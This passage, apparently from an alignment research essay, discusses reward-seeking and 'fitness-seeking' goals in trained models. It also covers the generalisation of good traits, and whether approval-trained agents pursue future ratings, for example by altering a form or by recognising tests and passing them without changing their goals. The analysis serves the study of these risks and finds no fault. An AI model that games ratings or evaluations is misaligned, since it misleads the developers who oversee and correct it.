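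Reward-seeking is one of several goals that fit this kind of training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people find it a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and leads to high reward without unnecessary reasoning. A family of related goals, which the essay calls fitness-seeking, has the same properties. For example, a model might want the score on the present step, or it might want whatever leads training to preserve its behaviour. The second goal extends beyond the present step, even if training credits each action only for results within that step.

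There is also evidence that good traits generalise. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved results on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour. The gains extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. This counts against the view that training teaches only narrow habits. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a model that is good at predicting what a test rewards would also do well on many of these tests.

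The most important question about an approval-trained agent's goals is whether it cares about later ratings. One-step training discourages this only when acting on it lowers the current rating. Altering the form on Monday lost the assistant a mark, so training would correct a model that altered it to improve Tuesday's marks. If altering the form had not affected Monday's marks, a model that cared about all its future marks would have scored as well as one that cared only about Monday's. Developers could include tasks in which raising tomorrow's rating slightly lowers today's. However, a model that recognised those tasks as tests could pass them without changing its goals, which is the problem that the invented documents were meant to avoid. Developers could use such documents to teach one copy of a model that a certain action raises its later ratings, and another copy that it lowers them.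 If only the first copy took the action, one-step training would not have made the model indifferent to the future.
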